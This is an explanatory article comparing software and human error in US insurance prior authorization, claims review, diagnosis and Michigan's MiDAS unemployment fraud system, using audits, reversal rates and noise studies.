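# AI decisions in insurance claims and medical care, compared with human decisions

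## How insurance claims and treatments are decided

Health insurers, public agencies and hospitals in the United States use software to decide, or help decide, whose treatment gets paid for and who gets treated. Doctors, nurses and claims examiners did this work before the software, still do much of it, and also make mistakes. Most disputes about these systems are therefore about how a machine's mistakes differ from a person's. Software may make more mistakes or fewer, repeat a single fault across thousands of cases, err in a way that nobody outside the company can check, or leave no identifiable person to answer for the result. Telling which of these applies requires knowing how the decision is made. What a patient experiences as one decision is usually a series of several, and software can be used at almost any step.

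### From the doctor's order to external review

Suppose a doctor orders an MRI scan of a patient's back, and the patient's plan requires prior authorization, meaning that the insurer must agree to pay before the scan takes place. The doctor's office sends a request with billing codes and parts of the medical record. The insurer then approves the request, denies it or asks for more information. If the dispute is clinical, the question is whether the scan is medically necessary, meaning that the patient's condition justifies it under the plan's rules.

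Software can play four roles in these decisions: extracting facts from records, sorting requests, recommending an answer and deciding. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a survey of insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an organization of US state insurance regulators, includes examples of each. One insurer was considering a tool that extracts the patient's details from the chart and matches them to the request. Another described scanning medical records to see whether they meet clinical criteria, which amounts to a recommendation if a person then makes the decision. A third had built a model that both sorted and decided, either approving a request automatically or sending it to a human reviewer. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, describes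 tools for doctors that turn a patient's visit into written notes and then help draft the request.

According to the federal consumer guide *Internal appeals*, an insurer has 15 days to explain a denial of prior authorization in writing, or 72 hours in urgent cases. Among the large insurers in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the median response to a standard request in 2025 took about a day. Those insurers denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage (private plans that provide US Medicare benefits, mainly to people over 65), 14% in Medicaid managed care (plans under the public program for people with low incomes), and 18% on the federal Marketplace (where people buy their own coverage).

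If the insurer approves, the patient has the scan. For longer treatment, such as a hospital stay, the insurer may also review the case during care and stop paying partway through. Afterwards the provider files a claim, which is a request for payment, and the insurer makes a second decision. Software helps at this stage by looking for duplicate bills, picking out expensive claims and sending difficult ones to examiners. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) found that insurers on the federal Marketplace denied 19% of claims from providers in their networks, about 85 million claims. Only 5% of the reasons they gave concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative problems, such as late or incomplete claims, and 36% were listed as "other". Arguments about machines and clinical judgment therefore apply to a small part of all denied claims, but to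 a larger part of prior authorization, where insurers do much of their clinical review.

A patient who objects has 180 days to file an internal appeal, in which the insurer reviews its own decision. The insurer must finish within 30 days if the patient has not yet received the care, or 60 days if they have. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents language models as a way for patients to fight denials. If the insurer upholds its denial, the patient has four months to request an external review by someone independent of the plan. External review covers denials that involve medical judgment or experimental treatment, and cancellations of coverage over allegedly false information, according to the companion federal guide, *External Review*. The reviewer has up to 45 days in a standard case, and the insurer must by law accept the decision.

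KFF found that Marketplace patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims in 2024, and that insurers upheld 66% of the denials they re-examined. There were 5,881 recorded external appeals, but the true number is higher because the government withholds very small figures. An error made early in the process will therefore usually stand unless the provider notices it and resubmits the claim.

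### Three kinds of software

The oldest kind of system applies fixed rules, which someone writes in advance and a program carries out. For example, a rule might deny a claim if one for the same patient, service and date has already come in. KFF notes that insurers have long used such decision trees to approve treatment. A bad rule gives a bad answer in every case it covers, but anyone who has the rule can read it and work through a case by hand.

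Programs that make statistical predictions use a rule estimated from records of earlier patients or claims, rather than one written by the developer. Their output is a probability, a score or a number of days. Some insurers in the regulators' survey were exploring models that flag claims they are likely to overpay or underpay, so that a person can look at them. A prediction describes what usually happens in similar cases, which may not hold for the patient at hand. Errors in the past records also carry over into the predictions. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Michelle Mello, co-author of a Stanford study of these tools, warned that a model trained on wrongful denials could "replicate a bad human system".

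Language models take in text and produce text. An insurer might use one to condense a long file of clinical notes into a page for a nurse reviewer, which one company in the survey was exploring. The nurse still makes the decision, but if the summary leaves out a failed course of physical therapy that would have justified a scan, the nurse may deny the request. A product can combine all three kinds of system. A language model might find a test result in the chart, a statistical model might turn it into a score, and a fixed rule might approve every request above a certain score.

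How many insurers use such tools depends on what counts as AI. KFF cites a figure of 84%, from a survey by NAIC, the insurance regulators' association. In that survey, 78 of 93 companies said they used AI or machine learning. The companies were mostly large ones operating in 16 states, and their answers were due in January 2025. NAIC's definition excluded fixed-rule scorecards, so the figure understates overall automation. But the definition included simpler statistical methods that many people would not call AI, and the survey counted every business use, including marketing. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* reports that, in the same survey, 37% of insurers used AI for prior authorization and 44% for adjudicating claims.

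The survey also shows that far more companies used or were considering AI for approvals than for denials. Of 76 companies selling individual coverage, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of those were already using it. Only nine were using, planning or exploring it for denials, including four already using it. The companies were reporting to their own regulators, so they might have presented their practices favorably, although the states had agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance. The survey did not cover Medicare Advantage or Medicaid plans.

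### Wrongful denials and wrongful approvals

An insurer can make two kinds of error, which a single accuracy figure combines. In a wrongful denial, the insurer refuses something the rules required it to grant, and the patient goes without care, waits for it or pays for it. In a wrongful approval, the insurer grants something the rules did not cover. The plan pays at first and may pass the cost on in premiums, and occasionally a patient undergoes a treatment that does no good.

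In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, the rules entitle 920 to approval and exclude 80. That 8% is close to the 7.7% of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

| Reviewer, human or machine | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | Total denied | Accuracy | Share of denials that are wrongful |
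|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 0 | 130 | 95% | 38% |
| Even-handed | 25 | 25 | 80 | 95% | 31% |
| Lenient | 0 | 50 | 30 | 95% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 80 | 0 | 92% | no denials |

The first three reviewers are equally accurate, but the strict one denies 50 people with valid requests and the lenient one denies none. The even-handed reviewer denies 80 requests, which is the right number, but 25 of those denials are wrong. The last row shows that high accuracy figures can mislead. When most requests deserve approval, a program that approves every request without examining it still scores 92%.

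### Four measures for comparing people and machines

A fair comparison starts with the rate of each kind of error. Nobody re-examines most decisions, so published figures tend to be reversal rates, the share of re-examined decisions that were overturned. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of 4.1 million denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, fully or in part. The share of all denials that were wrong may be different, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and a reversal can mean only that a missing document turned up. Even if every ruling on appeal was correct, that share could be anywhere from about 9%, if only the reversed denials were wrong, to about 98%, if all the unappealed ones were wrong too.

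The design of the appeal also matters. According to KFF's 2025 figures, which cover only the largest insurers and standard requests, 67% of appealed denials were reversed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on the Marketplace. Medicare Advantage plans must send every denial they uphold to an independent reviewer, and the federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes the plans review more carefully the first time.

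Two systems with the same error rate can differ in how many people a single fault affects. If 100 reviewers each decide 1,000 requests and get 5% wrong for unrelated reasons, they make 5,000 errors, spread across many kinds of patients. A program that decides the same requests with the same error rate also makes 5,000 errors, but they may all affect people with the same condition, and it may refuse those people again whenever they reapply. This is called correlated error, in which the same mistake occurs in many cases because they share one rule, model or data source. A single correction can fix all 5,000 errors at once. Human reviewers also make correlated errors when they work from the same faulty manual. In any given case, the important measure is how many people the fault affected before someone found and corrected it.

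Finding problems in these decisions depends on auditability, which is how far an outsider can reconstruct, re-run and test them. Software is naturally easier to test because an auditor can give a program the same case twice with one fact changed, whereas a human reviewer would remember the first time. But the auditor needs the right version of the program, the data it received and permission to examine them. The opposite of auditability is opacity, which can result from secrecy, complexity or poor record-keeping. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization*, a chapter by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, finds limited transparency into how these tools reach decisions.

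*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memo by the Pennsylvania insurance commissioner (Humphreys, 2025), reports that 59 of 84 companies audit their models and 69 document how accurate the results are. The Stanford brief says many insurers do not document accuracy, but in this survey only 15 companies did not. These records are internal, so they are of little use to patients and researchers who cannot see them.

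Accountability concerns who must explain a wrong decision, correct it and pay for it. Those responsible may include the insurer, the company that sold the software, the doctor who signed and the agency that runs the program. Responsibility can easily become unclear because outside companies are often involved in insurers' AI. Of the 78 insurers using AI, 65 had developed it with outside companies, bought it from them or used their components in it. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a firm that processes claims for employers' health plans of automatically denying claims in bulk without judging the medical necessity of each one. The firm settled, and the settlement created a fund to compensate patients for improper denials. The firm's system may not have used AI, since a fixed rule could also deny claims this way.

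### How much a person reviews

The Labor Department alleges human-free review, in which a decision is issued without any person examining the case. Approving claims this way is a common aim and easy to defend, because the patient gets a quick approval and the main risk is that the plan pays for something it should have denied. Denying claims this way is far more contentious, and some states now require a person to make denials that involve medical necessity.

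In a nominal review, a person signs the decision without examining the file. A real review requires someone to read the relevant records and to have the knowledge, time and authority to disagree with the software. The signature looks the same in either case, so to tell them apart, an outsider needs to know how long the reviewer spent, which documents they opened and how often they overruled the software's recommendation.

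In the regulators' survey, 54 of 84 companies said none of their algorithms ran without human intervention, and two said 75% did. These figures don't show how many decisions involved a human, because the survey counted algorithms, and a single algorithm may handle a million requests. The survey also did not ask what the human did. More usefully, one insurer reported that it monitors the timing of decisions to detect automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

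That bias can affect decisions even when the program has no power to deny requests. If a program approves the straightforward requests and passes on the rest, the reviewer knows that it did not approve any of the files they receive. A reviewer with an hour for each file can set that hint aside, but one with only a minute may deny the request because of it.

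## How often human reviewers and doctors are wrong

Appeals cover only contested decisions, so researchers get a better measure of human error by reviewing a random sample of past decisions, provided the second review is more reliable than the first. They can also give the same case to several people and compare their answers. This reveals errors even when nobody knows the correct answer, because if two examiners value the same claim differently, at least one is wrong.

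### The 2022 audit of Medicare Advantage denials

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services re-examined a random sample of denials in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The sample came from the about 283,000 denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued from June 1 to June 7, 2019. These insurers covered nearly 80% of the people in Medicare Advantage plans. The inspectors drew 250 denied prior authorizations and 250 denied payments, then removed 70 cases that did not belong in the study, such as duplicate bills and requests for benefits outside ordinary Medicare.

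Billing specialists checked the remaining 430 files against the rules the insurers had cited. In 162 cases the question was partly clinical, so a physician also read the medical records. A single physician could side with the insurer, but a finding that the patient needed the service required a panel of three physicians to agree. This made it harder for the audit to overstate the insurers' errors. However, the reviewers depended on the records the insurers sent them.

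| | Denied authorizations | Denied payments |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible denials in the week (estimate) | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| Share that met the rules | 13% | 18% |
| 95% confidence interval | 9% to 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Projected number that met the rules | 1,631 | 28,949 |
| Of those, reversed within three months | 343 | 10,140 |

After three months, the insurers had corrected about a fifth of the wrongly denied authorizations and about a third of the wrongly denied payments. In the sample, they reversed every wrongful denial of authorization that a patient or doctor appealed, but most patients and doctors never appealed.

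These percentages are shares of denials, and insurers approve most requests. In 2018 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 5% of authorization requests and 9.5% of payment requests. If the same rates applied in the audited week, insurers wrongly denied roughly 7 in every 1,000 authorization requests and 17 in every 1,000 payment requests. The inspectors did not sample approvals, so the audit can't be used to calculate how often approvals were wrong or how accurate the decisions were overall.

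An appendix describes all 30 authorization denials and 26 payment denials in which the reviewers found that the request had met Medicare's rules. In 17 of the 30 authorization cases, the insurer had applied its own clinical criteria, which were not in those rules. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, and its criteria allowed only one such device in that time. Another refused an MRI of an injured hand because the patient had not first had an X-ray, which might not have shown the injury. Criteria like these lead the human reviewers who apply them to make the same mistakes.

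Some of those 17 denials may have been allowed. Medicare officials told the inspectors that insurers can add evidence-based criteria that do not contradict Medicare's rules, but the guidance was too vague to settle individual cases. The 13% therefore measures how often insurers refused something that original Medicare, the government-run program, would probably have covered. The share that broke the rules for private plans could be lower.

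Of the 26 payment denials, 16 were caused by errors in the insurers' processing systems and eight by errors in manual review, according to the appendix. In one manual error, a claims analyst refused an entire $4,043 claim for breast reconstruction when only some of the items on it weren't covered. In one system error, a program chose the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider and so treated the provider as out of network. The insurer said the same fault may have affected 163 other payment requests. The inspectors considered the sample too small to estimate how common each cause was among all denials.

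The audit measures more than human error. Clinical staff reviewed the authorization requests, but staff and software shared the work on payments, and the inspectors did not compare their error rates. The 13% for authorization requests is closer to a human baseline than the 18% for payments, but it also reflects criteria that the insurers chose and staff had to apply.

More recent figures do not replace it. For *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the HHS Office of Inspector General analyzed how often nursing facility admissions were denied and how often those denials were appealed, without a new review of case files. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* reports that, for post-hospital care more broadly, investigators could not tell from the data alone how many denials were inappropriate. The office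 has announced a review of medical records for a sample of such cases. UnitedHealth, which had the most Medicare Advantage members of the 15 audited companies, has reviewed its own medical policies. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, notes that this review covered how the company develops its criteria but not how it applies them.

### Identical cases, different figures

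The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tested consistency directly while consulting for a large insurance company. He later described the results of this "noise audit" in *Noise* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman explains that the company wrote realistic cases like those its specialists handled every day, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud. About 50 people read the same case, and each put a dollar value on it.

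To compare two underwriters, who set the price of a policy, Kahneman divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. The median gap was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). With an average premium of $10,000, that means one underwriter asking $7,250 and another $12,750. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay on a claim, were 43% apart. The company's executives had expected a gap of about 10% between underwriters, according to Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*. The typical answer was about the same when Kahneman and his coauthors asked 828 executives from various industries.

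Whatever the correct premium was, those two underwriters' errors added up to at least $5,500. One senior executive estimated that inconsistent underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, because high quotes drove customers away and low ones lost money.

The result comes from one unnamed insurer and concerns dollar amounts. The 43% gap shows that trained staff there could disagree widely without their managers noticing, but it doesn't measure how often medical necessity decisions are wrong. A nurse who checks whether a patient has completed six weeks of physical therapy has much less room to differ from a colleague than an underwriter pricing the risk of fraud.

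### Bias and noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide error into bias and noise. Bias is error in one direction, such as a tendency to pay too little. Noise is variation between judgments that should be the same. For example, suppose the correct payment on a claim is $10,000, and five examiners in each of three offices value it independently.

| Office | The five payments | Bias | Noise | Typical error |
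|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $9,000 from all five | −$1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| East | $7,000, $8,500, $10,000, $11,500, $13,000 | $0 | $2,121 | $2,121 |
| South | $6,000, $7,500, $9,000, $10,500, $12,000 | −$1,000 | $2,121 | $2,345 |

Bias here is the average payment minus the correct one, and noise is the standard deviation of the five payments. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The three are linked by a simple formula:

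typical error² = bias² + noise²

For the South office, 1,000² plus 2,121² is about 5.5 million, whose square root is 2,345. Because both terms are squared, bias never cancels noise, and reducing either one makes the judgments more accurate.

The North office underpays every claimant by $1,000. Adding that amount to each payment would correct all of its errors, but comparing its examiners with each other would not reveal them, because the examiners agree. The East office pays the right amount on average, so its accounts look fine. However, four of its five examiners pay the wrong amount, so what claimants receive depends on who handles their claims, and overpaying some does not help those who are underpaid.

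The same distinction applies to yes-or-no decisions. In an Econlib review of the book, the economist Arnold Kling describes a lender that rejects the right proportion of applicants but still approves some bad ones and turns away some good ones. The even-handed reviewer in the earlier example, who denied 80 requests, 25 of them wrongly, has the same problem.

A program that applies one fixed rule to the same facts resembles the North office. It has no noise, but it can have any amount of bias. For example, a program that paid $1 on every claim would be perfectly consistent but heavily biased. Kling argues that reducing noise amounts to asking people to behave more like machines, which gives computers the advantage. That advantage applies only to the noise term in the formula.

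Noise has several sources, which call for different remedies. Some examiners are stricter overall than others, which the book calls level noise. Pattern noise arises when examiners respond differently to particular cases. One may be generous toward back pain and skeptical of depression, while a colleague is the reverse. Occasion noise arises when the same person judges the same case differently on another day. An insurer could reduce level noise by training its strictest examiners. According to Kling's review, the book describes pattern noise as the largest source in many systems. It is harder to spot because two examiners can have identical denial rates and still disagree about whom to deny.

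### Psychiatrists judging the same disability claim

Swiss disability insurers rely on psychiatrists to judge how much an applicant can still work. In *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (2019), Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues tested how closely these psychiatrists agree about real applicants. One psychiatrist interviewed each applicant, and three others watched the interview on video and read a summary of the medical file. All four then independently rated the applicant's capacity for work from 0% to 100%. The main rating was for alternative work, meaning a suitable job other than the applicant's last one, because insurers use that rating to calculate benefits.

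The researchers ran the test twice. In the first study, 19 psychiatrists rated 30 applicants, on average more than a year after a short training course. In the second, 35 psychiatrists rated 40 applicants, an average of 41 days after longer training. The videos of 15 of those 40 applicants came from the first study.

In an earlier survey of Swiss professionals, three-quarters of the psychiatrists would accept a gap of no more than 25 percentage points between two experts' ratings, and three-quarters of the lawyers, judges and insurers no more than 20. In the first study, 62% of pairs of ratings were within 25 points of each other, compared with 74% in the second. For five of the 30 applicants in the first study, one psychiatrist found full capacity for alternative work and another found none. No applicant in the second study received such opposite ratings for alternative work, though two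 did for their last job.

The researchers also calculated that real differences between applicants accounted for only about 43% of the variation in the ratings for alternative work, and the experts' general strictness or leniency for about 8%. The remaining 49% combined disagreements about particular applicants with random error. These proportions barely changed in the second study. A check on each expert's average rating would therefore miss most of the noise.

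These figures probably lie toward the high end of human disagreement, because no laboratory test measures work capacity and psychiatric claims leave more room for judgment than a request for a scan. The samples were small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the psychiatrists to the shorter or longer training, so the improvement may have had other causes. However, all the experts had some training in a common method, and the researchers suggest that untrained experts might agree just as poorly or worse.

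### Missed and delayed diagnoses

Doctors make errors before any insurer sees a request, and if a diagnosis is wrong, an insurer can apply its coverage rules correctly and still approve the wrong treatment. Error rates vary by disease, setting and doctor. Radiologists who screen mammograms for breast cancer miss anywhere from zero to more than 50% of cancers, according to strategy+business.

*Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (Auerbach, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the charts of 2,428 patients at 29 US academic medical centers. The patients were chosen at random from adults with general medical conditions who had died in the hospital or moved to intensive care in 2019. Two trained clinicians checked each chart for a missed or delayed diagnosis. They found such an error in 23% of patients, and judged that it contributed to temporary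 harm, permanent harm or death in about 18% of all patients. Among the 1,863 patients who died, they judged that a diagnostic error had contributed to the death in 6.6%.

The researchers chose patients who had done badly, so the 23% does not apply to hospital patients in general, and still less to people visiting a family doctor. Chart reviewers also know the patient's outcome, which can inflate the error rate by making a missed sign look more obvious than it was at the time. Unrecorded errors lower the rate, because a symptom that the doctor never asked about will not be in the chart.

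In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimate that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year, the most widely cited national figure. The researchers took the number of new cases of 15 dangerous vascular events, infections and cancers, including stroke, sepsis and lung cancer, from hospital data and cancer registries for 2012 to 2014. They multiplied those numbers by rates of error and serious harm from earlier studies, and then extrapolated to all other diseases. On average, doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in 11.1% of cases of the 15 diseases, and misdiagnosis led to serious harm in 4.4% of all cases of those diseases.

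Their plausible range runs from 598,000 to 1,023,000, and more conservative assumptions reduced the estimate to 549,000. About half of the total comes from diseases outside the 15 for which they had specific rates. The estimate supports the claim that diagnostic error does serious harm on a national scale, but it is too rough to show whether a particular AI system does better than doctors. That comparison requires the AI and the doctors to diagnose the same patients, and the correct diagnoses to be established independently.

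### Reasons and records

A person can explain a decision in a way that most software cannot, but the explanation may be mistaken. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but did not know that position had influenced them. None of them mentioned it when asked for a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

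According to a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, also titled *Noise*, irrelevant factors such as mood, the time since the last meal and the weather also sway professionals' judgments, and professionals often contradict their own earlier decisions on the same data. The Swiss psychiatrists rated their confidence in their own judgments at more than 7 out of 10 on average, even though Kunz and colleagues found that they often disagreed about the same person.

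Detailed forms do not fully solve the problem. The Swiss psychiatrists had to score each applicant's limitations in 13 areas, such as endurance and planning, before they rated the person's capacity for work. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 280 ratings from the two studies. Applicants with the same average limitation score of 1, on a scale from 0 to 4, received work capacity ratings from 5% to 100%. The average score alone could not predict the rating that determined the benefit, perhaps partly because an average can hide one severe limitation among many mild ones.

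The inspector general's office checked human insurance decisions against the records they left. It asked for the medical records, the insurer's reason for the denial, the rules and notices behind it, and any record of how the insurer reached the decision. With these, the reviewers could often show that a stated reason was false. One insurer refused a hospital bed to a 93-year-old, saying the records listed only high blood pressure, when the patient also had epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. Another cited internal criteria to refuse a follow-up visit after breast cancer but did not say which criterion the patient had failed to meet.

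An outsider can use such a file to judge whether the decision was right, but often can't tell from it why the reviewer went wrong. The reviewer of the hospital bed request may have skimmed the records, opened the wrong page or felt pressure to deny, and the paperwork would look the same in each case. A reviewer asked months later will give a new explanation, which may be no more reliable than the shoppers' explanations. An insurer can learn more by slipping the same test case into many reviewers' ordinary work and changing one fact for half of them. This can show what influences reviewers as a group, but not why one reviewer made a particular decision.

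## Michigan's unemployment insurance system: fraud findings with and without an investigator

Error rates for the same kind of decision made with and without a person are rarely published, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency produced them in 2017. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a program called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether claimants had obtained benefits by fraud. The program decided some cases alone, and the agency referred others to an investigator. When the agency later re-examined both groups, it reversed 85% of the fraud findings the program had made alone and 44% of those in the referred cases.

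In these figures, false accusations were roughly half as common when an investigator was involved. The investigators may not account for all of that difference, because staff often applied the same rules as the program, and cases were not assigned to them at random.

### How MiDAS reached a finding of fraud

Under Michigan law, a claimant commits fraud by receiving too much money through an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. Without intent, an overpayment is just a mistake. In a lawsuit by five claimants, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that the program, MiDAS, had no way to determine intent. MiDAS followed fixed rules, called logic trees, in which a claimant's answers to a form, or failure to answer, led to a set result. In a second 2020 opinion with the same title, the court described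 MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

The process usually began when MiDAS compared a person's benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to break those wages down by week, and if an employer did not, MiDAS divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing a job in early February. Spread over the quarter, that came to $723.62 a week, so Grifka appeared to have been working while unemployed. The same discrepancy would arise for anyone who worked for part of a quarter and properly claimed benefits for the rest, if the employer didn't supply weekly figures.

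Other cases depended on why a job had ended, since a worker who quits without good cause cannot claim benefits. Anthony Paris, a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center in Detroit, told Undark that the program automatically treated the employer's account as correct. Carmelita Colvin, who had worked for a cleaning company, received a demand for more than $13,000 because her employer had reported that she quit. At a hearing in late 2019, the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

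After MiDAS flagged a case, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen paperless correspondence got a generic email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud, and they had 10 days to respond. Others got a letter and had 14 days. The program searched records going back six years, so some of the people it flagged had long since stopped claiming benefits and had little reason to check their account. The agency did not try to confirm old addresses, and MiDAS kept sending letters to an address even after earlier ones had come back undelivered.

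The form asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and then why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Three of the eight answers to the second question led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant had denied intent in the first. One was "I needed the money", and the other two were that someone else had filed the claim or reported on the claimant's behalf. Failing to respond in time also led to a finding of intentional fraud. The US Department of Labor found that this was how MiDAS had decided most of the fraud cases the department examined.

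Some claimants could have seen the accusation. The court noted that the lead plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, regularly deleted the agency's emails, and that someone had accessed her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding. But ignoring an email that does not mention fraud is poor evidence that a claimant committed fraud.

After a finding of fraud, MiDAS issued two notices with the same title and form number. One explained the supposed overpayment. The other stated that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency, but did not explain why the agency thought so. The claimant had to repay the benefits with interest of 1% a month, plus a penalty of four times the overpayment, or usually twice if the overpayment was below $500. Cahoo's bill was $7,095 for benefits and $28,380 for the penalty. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for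 payment and then had the claimant's state and federal tax refunds intercepted. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

Claimants who called to ask what had happened often could not get through. Undark reports that the agency left about 90% of more than 260,000 calls unanswered in one month of 2014. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the fraud accusation only after the state had taken $11,000 from a tax refund. By the time he reached someone by phone, the appeal deadline had passed.

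The agency built the system partly to find more fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination because it is viewed as too punitive". The agency cut its staff by roughly a third around the time of the launch, according to Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015).

The same article gives figures suggesting that the staff's reluctance was reasonable. The Labor Department estimated that Michigan overpaid 7.2% of its unemployment benefits in 2009, and the state legislature's nonpartisan fiscal agency attributed only 0.7% of benefits to fraud. On those numbers, a rule that treated every overpayment as fraud would be wrong for about nine in ten overpaid dollars, even if it never mistook a correct payment for an overpayment.

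### The 93% and the final review

The best-known figure about MiDAS is the 93% reversal rate from the agency's first review. That review re-examined 22,427 cases, overturned 20,965 fraud findings and upheld 1,462, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency then reviewed the rest and published the results in August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). This final review covered every case from the MiDAS period in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed.

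| | Decided by computer alone | Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | All reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40,195 | 22,589 | 62,784 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% | 70% |
| Findings reversed | about 34,200 | about 9,900 | 43,928 |
| Findings upheld | about 6,000 | about 12,700 | 18,856 |

The agency gave only rounded percentages for the two groups, so the count for each group is approximate. The exact total of 43,928 comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

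The 93% and 85% reversal rates are compatible if the first review covered part of the computer-only group. The other 17,768 computer-only cases would then include about 13,200 reversals (74%), which would bring the rate for the whole group to 85%. The agency's announcements do not confirm this, and its categories seem to have shifted. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (January 2017), the agency counted about 30,000 remaining cases that had involved staff. The final review put only 22,589 cases in the referred group, so the agency may have reclassified some of the staff cases as decided by computer alone.

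The 93% figure covers only the first 22,427 MiDAS cases. In *Automated Stategraft*, the law professor Rachael Kohl applies it to more than 60,000 fraud findings, which would mean about 56,000 were wrongful. The final review found about 12,000 fewer wrongful findings than that.

These are counts of cases, and some people had more than one. The agency put the number of people at 49,910. The district court cited a state spreadsheet of 67,740 "individuals", but that is almost exactly the total number of cases (62,784 reviewed plus 4,955 resolved on appeal).

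### What the investigators changed

If investigators had handled the 40,195 computer-only cases and the reversal rate had fallen to 44%, the agency would have made about 16,500 fewer wrongful findings. That estimate assumes the two groups contained similar cases. The agency did not refer cases at random, and it might have sent investigators the ones with more evidence or with a claimant who had replied. Stronger cases would be reversed less often even if investigators did not improve the decisions.

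The review also makes the investigators look worse than they were, because it included only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and left out everyone an investigator cleared. Suppose investigators received 40,000 cases, cleared 17,000 and accused the other 23,000. The 44% would describe only the people they accused, and the figures would omit the 17,000 false accusations they prevented. The agency's results don't include the actual number cleared.

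The 85% is the share of computer-only fraud findings that the agency withdrew. The agency considered a fraud finding wrong if there had been no overpayment or no intent to deceive. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. Someone who had mistakenly received $1,000 might still owe $1,000 after the reversal, rather than $5,000 plus interest.

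A reversal also does not prove that the claimant was honest. The reviewers overturned every finding based on a failure to answer the agency's questions, because silence is not evidence of intent, but some of those people may have lied to get benefits. Overturning these findings probably raised the reversal rate most among the computer-only cases, where a missed deadline could automatically lead to a finding of fraud. The agency was also reviewing its own work, under pressure from a lawsuit and the federal government, while the Medicare Advantage audit used an independent panel.

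The clearest evidence about the investigators comes from the agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. It gave a reason for each group of reversals:

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals | Approximate cases |
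|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over the quarter | 72% | 4,950 |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 340 |
| An appeals office had sent the case back | 0.5% | 30 |

Nearly three-quarters of the staff's reversed findings came from the same wage averaging that MiDAS used. The software and the staff shared this error, so adding a person did not remove it. The Labor Department had since disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures. All other reasons account for about 1,920 reversals, or 13% of the cases reviewed. This shows how much of the problem came from a single rule, but the 13% isn't an estimate of what investigators would have got wrong under better rules, because a case could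 have had more than one fault.

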